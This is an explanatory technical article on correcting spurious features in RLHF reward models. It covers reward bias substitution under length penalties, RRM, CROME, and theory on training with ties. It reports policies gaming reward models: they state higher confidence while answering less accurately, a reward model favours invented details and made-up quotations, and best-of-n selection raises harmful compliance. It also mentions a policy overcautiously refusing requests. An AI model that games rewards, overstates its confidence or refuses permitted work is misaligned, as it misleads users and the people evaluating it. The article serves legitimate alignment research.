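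### Shorter answers, and fewer right ones

All these methods target one feature. Lamparth and colleagues argue that when one spurious feature is weakened, training still pushes the policy just as hard to raise its score, so the policy may exploit another spurious feature instead. They call this reward bias substitution, and tested it with the simple penalty.

Their policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and their reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt (four here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They set the penalty strength λ to 0, 4 or 8. When λ is 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points and a 150-token answer loses 12. They did four 600-step runs at each strength, each with a different random seed.

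To measure factual accuracy, the researchers asked the trained policies 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. For each question, the policy had to write an answer and state how likely that answer was to be right. The researchers also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The table gives averages over the four seeds.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
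|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last row gives the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

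The length penalty worked as intended, and MMLU scores did not fall. But the most strongly penalised policies got many more TriviaQA questions wrong while expressing slightly more confidence. Training without the penalty did not change these measures, so RLHF alone does not explain the results. Sycophancy, measured by how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, did not change significantly.

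Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to hedging. Models that are unsure tend to write longer answers full of qualifications, and earlier studies found that reward models score the same answer higher when its stated confidence is higher. A length penalty lowers the scores of hedged answers further because they are longer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change.

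The explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so most of the growth in calibration error comes from wrong answers. Dropping a hedge should not make a model name the wrong author for a book. The score stayed stable on MMLU, where each answer is a single letter. This suggests that the model kept its knowledge and that something went wrong in producing free-form answers, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

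The size of the effect is also uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and at λ = 4 the changes in confidence and accuracy are near or within the noise. The policies were trained for the same number of steps but may not have moved equally far from the starting model, so some of the damage could come from a larger overall change rather than from penalising length.

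### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward changed and whether any spurious feature changed besides the one the developers targeted.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay put | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
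| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They count the λ = 8 runs as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as the other spurious feature. But with MMLU as the true reward, the same runs would count as neutral substitution.

The definition of a "contaminated success" is also broader than the name suggests, because it includes any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease. A length penalty that also made answers less sycophantic would qualify.

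Overcorrection can happen because the developers subtracted too much or because length carried real information. To tell which may have happened, Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting a fraction c of the estimated length effect and trying several values of c between 0 and 1. If some fraction works better than no correction, the full correction was too strong, and if none does, length was useful.

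### Why the audit cannot tell them apart

The first section mentioned a proof that no score on a fixed set of examples can separate these outcomes. The proof uses a short calculation. Suppose the reward model's score is length + confidence + accuracy, with each feature on a standard scale, and the true reward is accuracy alone. Projecting out length leaves confidence + accuracy.

RLHF makes each response more likely in proportion to exp(score/β), so it favours whatever tends to accompany a high score. If long answers from the starting policy tend to be hedged, rewarding length also lowers confidence. Removing the reward for length then brings confidence back up. When the features follow bell curves, the effects of the correction are exactly

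change in confidence = −ρ/β

change in accuracy = −σ/β

where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's answers, and σ the correlation between length and accuracy. The table sets β = 1. It follows the proof's four cases, with the sign of ρ reversed to match the GRPO experiment.

| Starting policy's longer answers are | ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
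|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| Less accurate and less confident | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| More accurate and less confident | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| More accurate | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Neither ρ nor σ describes the audit distribution, so every audit score is the same in all four rows, and adding more features or harder pairs to the audit does not help.

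There is an exception when the audit examples come from the starting policy. A developer who knows β can then weight each example by exp(score/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

The choice of audit examples can also change the correction. Suppose the score contains length + length², so that it falls with length for very short answers and rises with length for longer ones. In one worked case, Lamparth and colleagues estimate a length weight of 1.0 from audit examples of typical length, and −1.4 from examples that are 1.5 standard deviations shorter. Subtracting the negative weight adds a reward for length. With the same reward model and starting policy, the first correction lowers the true reward by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.14.

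Tests that only count correct rankings also miss changes in the spread of scores, which can affect training. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but in training it has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy stays closer to its starting point. Subtracting a length term usually changes the spread too.

The positive theorem is that measurements on the two trained policies are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which refer only to those policies, but it is useful in practice because developers can use it to decide what to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train, or select responses from, at least two unrelated starting policies. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside an independent measure of quality. They still need a list of spurious features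 and some access to the true reward, and a clean result covers only the listed features.

### Testing two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing methods for removing length bias. The first, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length across many responses and subtracts it from the scores. The second, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. For each prompt, a small Llama model generated 64 answers and the reward model selected the one with the highest score. This procedure, called best-of-64, optimises the reward without training a policy.

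Selection compares answers to the same prompt, but the calibration curve mixes answers to different prompts. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have 100 and 120 words and both score 2, while two answers to a harder prompt have 300 and 320 words and both score 4. Across all four, the score rises by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting that trend gives 1 and 0.8 for the first prompt, and the same for the second. This removes almost all of the overall correlation, but the shorter answer to each prompt now scores higher than the longer one, when the two were previously tied.

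Results were similar on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Across five reward models, calibration cut the average size of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the correlations within prompts and how often, after adjusting for length, a judge preferred the answer the calibrated reward model chose to the one the original chose. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

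| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 8B (RewardBench 2) | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
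| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, three of the reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The damage to quality was small and inconsistent. The smallest Skywork model ended with the strongest preference for short answers, yet its choices improved slightly. The clearest loss was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the RewardBench 2 model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

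These tests show that a correction can pass its own checks and still fail in practice, but they do not show substitution, because length was the only feature the researchers measured. The comparison between the two methods needs some care, because Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer worked on both the better-performing method and the paper that tested it. The calibration was also run at a fixed strength, although the method allows it to be adjusted. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, DPO policies trained on calibrated rewards had length-adjusted win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than policies trained on uncalibrated ones.

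Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward bias. In five, including these two, they found that true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported that policies improved but did not track other spurious features that might have changed. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward. None measured confidence in the policy's own responses. Many of these corrections may work well, but most of the works lack the evidence needed to tell.

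### How far one experiment carries

The theorems prove that substitution is possible and that the usual tests would miss it, but not how often it happens. The evidence on frequency comes from one controlled experiment, which used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and capped training answers at 256 tokens.

Two other studies offer inconclusive evidence of the same effect. Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was that the policy was overcautious and refused requests. They did not measure whether a policy trained without the penalty refused less. Wu and colleagues trained a policy on separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. When they gave relevance more weight, responses became shorter and the other two rewards fell,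 but these were the training rewards rather than independent measures of quality.

There is better evidence that other exploitable faults exist. Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy audited the same Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used, by rewriting responses without changing their length. The reward model favoured ten of the 17 features they tested even though a strong language model judged that those ten made responses worse. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A policy that can no longer gain reward by writing more could learn to use any of these instead, although nobody has shown this happening.

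The experiment therefore justifies checking for substitution after every length correction, but not assuming that it has occurred. The check takes little work compared with training a reward model, since it needs only one more policy run and some questions with known answers. In this experiment, whether the harm was visible depended on whether the questions came from TriviaQA or MMLU.

### Correcting several biases at once

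If weakening one bias can strengthen another, developers might correct all the known ones together. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) do this in *BIASREDUCER* without retraining the reward model. They change only its last layer, the weights that turn the model's internal representation of a response into a score.

The method first learns to detect named attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy inside the reward model. It uses natural differences between responses, along with rewrites that deliberately change one attribute. For each attribute, it finds the direction C in the internal representation that varies with it, then reduces the last layer's use of that direction:

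w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

With w = (2, 3) and C = (1, 0), a strength of λ = 1 gives (0, 3), and λ = 0.5 gives (1, 3). The chosen λ is the one that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount.

For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. One version applies only the top-ranked edit and another combines several. On RM-Bench's Hard split, the average accuracy of five reward models rose from 52.5% to 58.7% with one edit and to 60.8% with several. A baseline that retrained the reward models reached 56.7%.

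Gains on the Hard split alone are ambiguous, because a bias against long answers would also produce them. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against such a bias, since ordinary preference pairs tend to favour the longer answer and a strong preference for short answers would reduce accuracy on them.

Liu and colleagues address the criticism more fully than most of the surveyed work, because they also used an edited reward model to select responses and to train policies. They did this with two policies from different model families. An independent language model rated the responses as less needlessly long and less sycophantic, with about the same quality. The decline in both attributes is evidence that the edits do not undo one another, but the method sets out to correct both, so the result does not show whether some other feature grew. A general rating of quality could also fail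 to detect a loss of factual accuracy, just as MMLU failed to detect one in the GRPO experiment.

The proof also applies to combined corrections. Projecting out five features sets their weights to zero on the audit examples, but the trained policy can still shift any of those features, or a sixth. Removing two linked features, such as length and hedging, may also discard information about quality that they carry together.

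BiasReducer could help because it determines which edits a dataset requires without using preference labels, so developers could repeat that step on the policy's own responses as training proceeds. The edits would still come from the original data and would cover only the attributes that someone had named.

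## Edited answers: breaking correlations by adding counterfactual training pairs

Every correction in the last section requires someone to name the feature to remove. Length is easy to name, but a reward model may also give higher scores to answers with a stock opening phrase or triple spaces between words, and nobody can list every such feature in advance. Two methods, both developed largely at Google DeepMind, try to avoid needing a list by adding training pairs in which surface features no longer predict the preferred answer, without changing the reward model's architecture.

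### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that both responses in an ordinary preference pair always address the prompt, so a reward model can do well without using the prompt. If the winner is longer in 80% of pairs, a model that always picks the longer response will be right 80% of the time.

They describe the problem with a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one quantity influences another:

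- prompt and both responses → contextual signal S
- both responses → artefact A
- S → preference label C
- A → C (the arrow in doubt)

S is how much better one response serves this particular prompt. A covers whatever a reader could notice without seeing the prompt, such as length, bold type or a set phrase. The designers want a reward model with no arrow from A to C. But if S and A always move together, as accuracy and length do in the opening example, models with and without that arrow fit the data equally well.

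RRM, short for robust reward model, shuffles the dataset twice so that each prompt gets two randomly chosen partner examples. Each prompt then has six responses available: its own winner and loser, and a winner and loser from each partner. Six responses make 15 pairs, which get their labels by simple rules:

| Pair | How many | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own winner and own loser | 1 | Original label |
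| One of the prompt's own responses and a borrowed one | 8 | Own response wins |
| Two borrowed responses | 6 | Tie |

Suppose the prompt asks how to boil an egg. Its own losing response is two plain sentences, and the response borrowed from another prompt is a long, bulleted guide to income tax. In the new pair, the two sentences are labeled the winner. Half of the borrowed responses won their original comparisons and half lost, so length and bullet points are roughly balanced between the two sides of the new pairs.

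Most of these pairs are too easy for a reward model to learn anything from. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the correct one (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie). For example, they dropped a tied pair if the model gave one answer a 0.6 probability of winning, but kept it if the model gave 0.8. They began with 700,000 pairs and ended with 2.4 million, so they kept about a third of the pairs they checked. The filter probably corrects some bias by itself, because a reward model that favors long answers makes most of its mistakes on pairs where the shorter answer should win, and the filter keeps those pairs. In the final data, winning answers were shorter on average than losing ones.

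### Similar quality in fewer words

Each reward model was a version of Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's open model, that read two responses side by side and picked one. On RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs, accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gain came from difficult chat questions (51.54% to 65.57%) and safety (78.54% to 83.90%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%.

Liu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO. The starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst to form a training pair. They evaluated the policies on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of ten, and AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a policy's answers beat GPT-4's.

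| Reward model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 41.07% | 33.46% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 37.13% | 48.29% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 43.31% | 52.49% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 43.24% | 51.73% | 1,722 |

The 19-point gain is in the length-adjusted win rate. The raw win rate rose by only about 2 points, so the policy won slightly more often with answers 29% shorter. This is a real improvement, but mostly in length. ODIN, which targets length alone, did about as well on MT-Bench, and leaving out the ties made almost no difference. With best-of-64 selection instead of training, the raw win rate rose from 57.62% to 63.03% and the length-adjusted rate from 40.52% to 62.82%.

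Tests with planted features give better evidence that RRM works on correlations other than length. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the winning responses in the training data and retrained both kinds of reward model. They then added the phrase to candidate answers at random and had each reward model select the best answer. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the other model did, although its procedure does not specifically target opening phrases. A second test with an emoji gave the same result.

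The labelling rules can favour unsafe responses because they assume that even a losing response is acceptable for its own prompt. If the prompt asks for help with a crime, the losing response may be a set of instructions, and RRM will label it the winner over harmless text about something else. RRM will also label two responses borrowed from other prompts as equal, even if one is safe and the other is unsafe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these problems and suggest screening the new pairs with a separate safety model.

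### One question through CROME

RRM's new pairs teach relevance but contain little about what makes one relevant answer better than another. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROME (causally robust reward modelling), which is meant to teach this difference. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the qualities that should matter for each question and rewrites answers to have more or less of one of them. The rationale is that only a few qualities make an answer good, whereas spurious features are countless.

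The paper follows one question through most of the procedure:

1. The question asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer explains how greenhouse gases and changes in land use warm the planet. The rejected answer has the same two rows with thinner explanations, and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that does not exist.
2. The language model names five attributes and weights them: accuracy 0.3, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.2, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.1. For each one, it lists five things that would raise or lower it. Referring to an unavailable table lowers clarity.
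3. It makes the preferred answer worse, one attribute at a time. In the accuracy version, greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". In the completeness version, the description cells are empty. The original wins each of these pairs.
4. It improves the rejected answer in the same way. The accuracy version adds that the gases trap heat. Here the edited answer wins.
5. A language model checks whether each edit changed only its target. Nine of the ten passed. The more concise version of the rejected answer, which had lost the table's header row, failed.

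The neutral pairs are meant to teach the reward model to ignore everything else, and they require no new editing. CROME takes two existing answers, puts them under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. In the published example, two summaries of an English Renaissance comedy appear under a question about the RS232 and RS485 standards for data cables. Two versions of the global-warming table could be used in the same way.

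The additions multiply the dataset by 21, and a filter like RRM's cuts that to about 3.5. Pairs with a winner use the usual loss. A tie uses the average of the losses for the two possible labels:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the gap between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2. Srivastava and colleagues put the cost of generating the edits at about $120, against $300 to train the reward model.

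### From benchmarks to policies

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Gemma-2-9B-IT on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. One of the tests, reWordBench, alters RewardBench examples in ways that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrases, typing errors and stray quotation marks. reWordBench was not public, so the researchers rebuilt it from its description.

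| Measure | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.55% | 75.20% | 74.02% |
| RewardBench | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |
| reWordBench | 59.97% | 64.68% | 72.71% |
| RewardBench pairs with the correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.54% | 67.74% | 83.24% |
| DPO policy, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 77.7% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO policy, adjusted for length | 52.4% | 56.2% | 59.9% |
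| DPO policy, average answer length | 3,572 | 3,774 | 3,445 |

CROME did worst on held-out pairs from its own dataset and best on the other reward-model tests. This is what one would expect if the held-out pairs share the training data's spurious correlations.

CROME's lead over RRM depends on the set-up. On RewardBench, it shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.0 when the reward model scores each answer separately, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and to 1.1 with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. On the newer RewardBench 2, CROME does much better than RRM on factual questions (65.26% against 55.79%), but worse on mathematics (61.75% against 66.12%) and on following precise instructions (31.87% against 37.50%).

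The policies went through three rounds of DPO, with four new responses to each prompt in every round. CROME's policy scored 1.1 points below RRM's before adjusting for length and 3.7 points above it after. These runs also tested RRM a second time. Its length-adjusted gain over the ordinary reward model was 3.8 points, compared with 19 in the first test, and its answers became slightly longer. The second test used narrower training data and more rounds of DPO, and neither experiment shows which difference mattered.

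In best-of-32 selection, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice to RRM's for 45% of prompts and RRM's for 22%, with ties on the rest. The safety results are less encouraging than the paper's summary of them. On WildGuardTest, a set that includes harmful requests, the measure is how often the selected answer complied:

| Candidates per prompt | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.76% | 32.47% | 32.18% |
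| 8 | 38.49% | 38.24% | 36.42% |
| 32 | 42.11% | 41.70% | 39.39% |

Selecting from more candidates increased harmful compliance under all three reward models, including CROME. The increase was slowest with CROME, so its advantage grew with the number of candidates, as Srivastava and colleagues emphasise.

The evidence for both methods therefore comes from policies as well as fixed benchmarks, but the optimisation was weak because the reward model picked from only four or five samples for training and at most 64 for selection. Neither paper reports a long reinforcement-learning run, where reward hacking is usually worst. Neither team measured stated confidence or factual recall in the trained policies, which the length penalty had harmed.

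### What a tie under the wrong question can teach

Srivastava and colleagues compared several kinds of neutral pair. The table gives each version's gain over RRM in percentage points.

| Ties added to the causal edits | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| Two answers under an unrelated question | +5.4 | +8.1 |
| An answer and its paraphrase | +3.3 | +9.9 |
| The better answer, and the worse one rewritten to match its content | +3.4 | +12.5 |
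| A mixture of unrelated questions and matched content | +4.6 | +11.3 |

They chose ties that used unrelated questions, which scored best on RewardBench, and credit the ties with making the reward model robust. On reWordBench, which tests robustness more directly, the model trained with these ties did slightly worse than the one trained without ties. Ties that kept the original question and edited the answer did better. The causal edits produced most of the improvement on both benchmarks.

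A simple formula suggests why unrelated questions may teach less than they seem to. Let relevance be 1 for an answer that addresses the question and 0 for one that does not, and suppose that a reward model has learned

score = relevance × (10 + length)

Under this rule, a relevant answer always beats an irrelevant one, and two irrelevant answers tie at zero. The rule fits every pair that RRM builds from borrowed responses and every tie that CROME builds from an unrelated question, yet it still favors the longer of two relevant answers. The ties remove a length bias only if the reward model treats length the same way in relevant and irrelevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues nearly concede this when they say that their ties teach a reward model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant.

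Real networks seem to generalize somewhat from the added training pairs, since RRM's policy wrote shorter answers in its first test. But its answers were longer in the second test, which suggests that this generalization is not reliable.

### When the editor changes too much

Moving an answer to another question cannot introduce an editing error, because nobody rewrites anything. The causal edits can introduce errors, as in the global-warming example. All five improved versions dropped the reference to the missing table, although the language model had listed that reference as a fault of clarity. Three of them added that greenhouse gases trap heat. The deliberately wordy version of the preferred answer should only have added padding, but it also claimed that sunlight reflected from cleared land causes warming. The checker passed this version even though that claim contradicts the sentence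 before it.

Some unrequested changes are harmless. An answer that improves in two respects instead of one is still better, so its label is still correct. But if an unrequested change regularly appears in the preferred answers or in the rejected ones, the edits create a new spurious correlation.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how such changes distort measurements. The researchers added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the errors, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that the reward model penalises opening vowels, but the corrected errors explain the difference.

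Their solution is to rewrite each text twice. When GPT-4o changed the review back to begin with a vowel, the errors stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, as expected for an opening vowel. The correction assumes that the editor makes the same kinds of unrequested change in both directions, and that those changes add to the score independently of the target attribute.

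CROME compares original answers with single rewrites, so it lacks this correction, but its design provides some balance. Edited text wins when the edit is an improvement and loses when it is not. If the filter keeps similar numbers of each kind of pair, a habit that appears in all the editor's rewrites, such as tidy spelling, should not predict the winner overall. A habit that reverses with the direction of the edit will still predict it. For example, if the editor lengthens answers to improve them and shortens them to make them worse, the longer answer wins every time.

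Srivastava and colleagues checked for this. The length gaps between winners and losers were closer to zero in the edited pairs than in the original data, and a language model judged the improved answers no more sycophantic than the answers they came from. These results are reassuring about length and sycophancy, but the researchers had to choose those features. Checking the edits therefore requires a list of spurious features, even though the training doesn't.

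*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) gives another example of a seemingly simple edit going wrong. A model trained to make text less formal inserted filler phrases, which made the sentences longer and harder to read. Human review may not settle whether an edit preserved the meaning, either. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged 81.8% of rewritten claims consistent with the originals, but their agreement was low (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

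CROME's accuracy depends heavily on the editor's ability. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT, CROME's accuracy on reWordBench fell from 73.07% to 67.90%, and it lost more than half of its lead over RRM. CROME does more than copy the editor's verdicts, because the reward model trained on Gemini's edits scored 87.90% on RewardBench, while Gemini scored 84.96% when it judged the pairs directly. However, Gemini judged without a list of attributes and might have done better with one.

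Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious approach in *DynaCF*, replacing free rewriting with fixed substitution rules and using the edited answers only to decide how much weight to give each existing pair. They acknowledge that even these edits may sometimes remove useful information, and they tested the reward models on fixed benchmarks without using them to train a policy.

### Who decides what should matter

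Unlike CROME, the method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite rejected responses to exhibit one of these biases, then trained reward models to prefer the chosen response to the rewritten one. On test pairs that differed mainly in one bias, the reward models' choices conflicted with the majority of three human judges 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4% before this training.

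Vagueness and jargon accounted for most of the gain. Disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models' original preference for these two features was no stronger than people's, so there was little to correct. But in every added pair the response with the named feature is the rejected one, which trains the reward model to penalize the feature rather than give it no weight. GPT-4o's style also appears only in the rejected responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the reward models on fixed comparisons and did not train a policy with them.

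CROME avoids this kind of overcorrection because it does not specifically penalize spurious features. Accuracy on RewardBench fell substantially when Srivastava and colleagues based the edits on emoji, length, formatting, fluency and grammatical voice instead of the model's chosen attributes.

The method still depends on a list of attributes, which a language model now writes. If the language model leaves out an important attribute, no causal edit will teach it to the reward model. The researchers compared the attributes that Gemini and Gemma named for 50 questions and found that, on average, about 3.5 to 3.7 of the five overlapped, so more than a quarter of the attributes treated as core depend on which model a developer uses.

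The models can also agree on an attribute that is not a core feature. For one question, about what follows from a sentence describing a baby dressed in pink, both models listed confidence among the five qualities of a good answer. Edits along that attribute would produce pairs in which the more confident answer wins, which would train the reward model to give higher scores to confident answers. In the length-penalty experiment, confidence increased as accuracy fell.

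## Training on pairs of equal quality

RRM and CROME create ties by pairing a question with two answers to other questions, and these ties added little to either method. Moya and colleagues study a stricter kind of tie, in which both responses answer the same prompt equally well. They argue for such ties by first explaining why ordinary preference training rewards spurious features.

### Where the spurious weight comes from

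The theory describes each response by a list of numerical features φ, some core and some spurious, and assumes that changing a spurious feature alone never changes an annotator's preference. The policy is log-linear, which means that its probability of giving a response is proportional to exp(θ · φ), with one weight in θ for each feature. From here on, let θ stand for how far training has moved those weights from the starting model, and Δφ for the winner's features minus the loser's. The DPO loss then simplifies to

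loss = −log σ(β θ · Δφ)

With β = 1 and starting weights of zero, this is also the loss of an ordinary reward model that scores responses with a weighted sum, so the results apply to both.

The quantity inside σ is the margin, the winner's lead in reward. No general formula gives the best weights exactly, so Moya and colleagues assume that margins are small and replace σ(z) with the straight line 1/2 + z/4. The line is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. Training then settles where

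Σθ = (2/β) μ

Here μ lists the average gap between winner and loser in each feature, and Σ is the matrix of average products of these gaps. Each diagonal entry of Σ is one feature's mean squared gap, and the other entries show how far the gaps in two features go together. A least-squares fit that tries to give every winner the same lead over its loser, θ · Δφ = 2/β, gives the same equation. A feature can therefore gain weight because winners tend to have more of it, or because using it makes the lead more even from pair to pair.

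Moya and colleagues call these two sources mean bias and correlation leakage. The table shows each separately for one core and one spurious feature, with β = 1 and diagonal entries of 1.

| Average gap (core, spurious) | Off-diagonal entry of Σ | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.04 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 0.05, 0 | 0.5 | 0.133 | −0.067 |
| 0.05, 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
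| 0.05, 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0 |

The top row has only mean bias. Winners have more of the spurious feature on average, so it gets a positive weight. The next row has only leakage, and the spurious feature gets a negative weight even though winners and losers have the same amount of it on average. Because the two features rise and fall together, subtracting some of the spurious feature cancels part of the variation in the core feature and makes the winner's lead more consistent. If the spurious feature were length, this reward model would penalise it even though annotators were indifferent to it.

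Mean bias and leakage both affect the spurious weight in the third row. The paper's general formula divides that weight of 0.04 into 0.107 from mean bias and −0.067 from leakage. Multiplying out the equation confirms the row's values, since 1 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.10, which is twice 0.05, and 0.5 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.04 = 0.08, which is twice 0.04.

More data from the same source removes neither part, because μ and Σ in the equation describe the source itself. Extra pairs only make the estimates of μ and Σ more precise.

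Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is zero only where the two sources cancel exactly, as in the bottom row. They cancel in the familiar case where annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge core features alone, and the reward model observes those features perfectly. The winners' average lead in the spurious feature is then exactly what its correlation with the core feature produces, here 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The spurious weight is nonzero when winners have more or less of the spurious feature than the core feature accounts for. This happens if annotators like the feature for its own sake, which violates the theory's assumption about preferences, or if the reward model observes quality imperfectly, so that the spurious feature helps it predict the winner. At least one of these is probably true of most real preference data.

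### What a tie adds

A tie enters training as an ordinary pair with the usual loss, and a coin toss decides which response counts as the winner. The random labels cancel out in μ, because a spurious gap of 3 is equally likely to go in either direction and so averages zero. But the squared gap is 9 either way, so ties raise the spurious feature's diagonal entry in Σ. If a quarter of the training pairs are ties, there is one tie for every three ordinary pairs, and the entry rises by 3. The core gap in a tie is zero, so the entries that involve the core feature don't change.

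Suppose the current weights score one of two equally good responses higher by a margin of 1, and a coin flip decides which response is labeled the winner. If the higher-scoring response is labeled the winner, the loss pushes the margin up with a strength of 1 − σ(1) = 0.27. If it is labeled the loser, the loss pushes the margin down with a strength of 0.73, so on average the margin shrinks. The two responses have the same core features, so the core weight contributes nothing to the margin, and the whole correction falls on the spurious weight.

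The table below shows the effect of raising the spurious diagonal entry from 1 to 4 in the example. The last two columns give the winner's average lead, first on pairs like the training pairs and then on pairs where the average spurious gap has reversed from 0.04 to −0.04.

| Training data | Core weight | Spurious weight | Lead, same kind of pairs | Lead, spurious gap reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
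| Ordinary pairs | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.0056 | 0.0024 |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 0.096 | 0.008 | 0.0051 | 0.0045 |

The core weight rises, although no tie acts on it directly, because the spurious feature no longer accounts for part of the preferences. As the number of ties grows, the core weight approaches 0.1 and the spurious weight approaches 0, the values that training would reach if the spurious feature did not exist. The model's lead shrinks by about a tenth under training conditions and nearly doubles when the correlation reverses. Training still needs some ordinary pairs, because the model cannot learn from ties whether accuracy is good or bad.

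With several spurious features, it matters which of them the ties vary. Add a second spurious feature to the example, with the same average gap of 0.04 and the same 0.5 entries linking every pair of features:

| Ties | Core weight | Spurious feature 1 | Spurious feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Vary feature 1 only | 0.078 | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| Vary both, independently | 0.093 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

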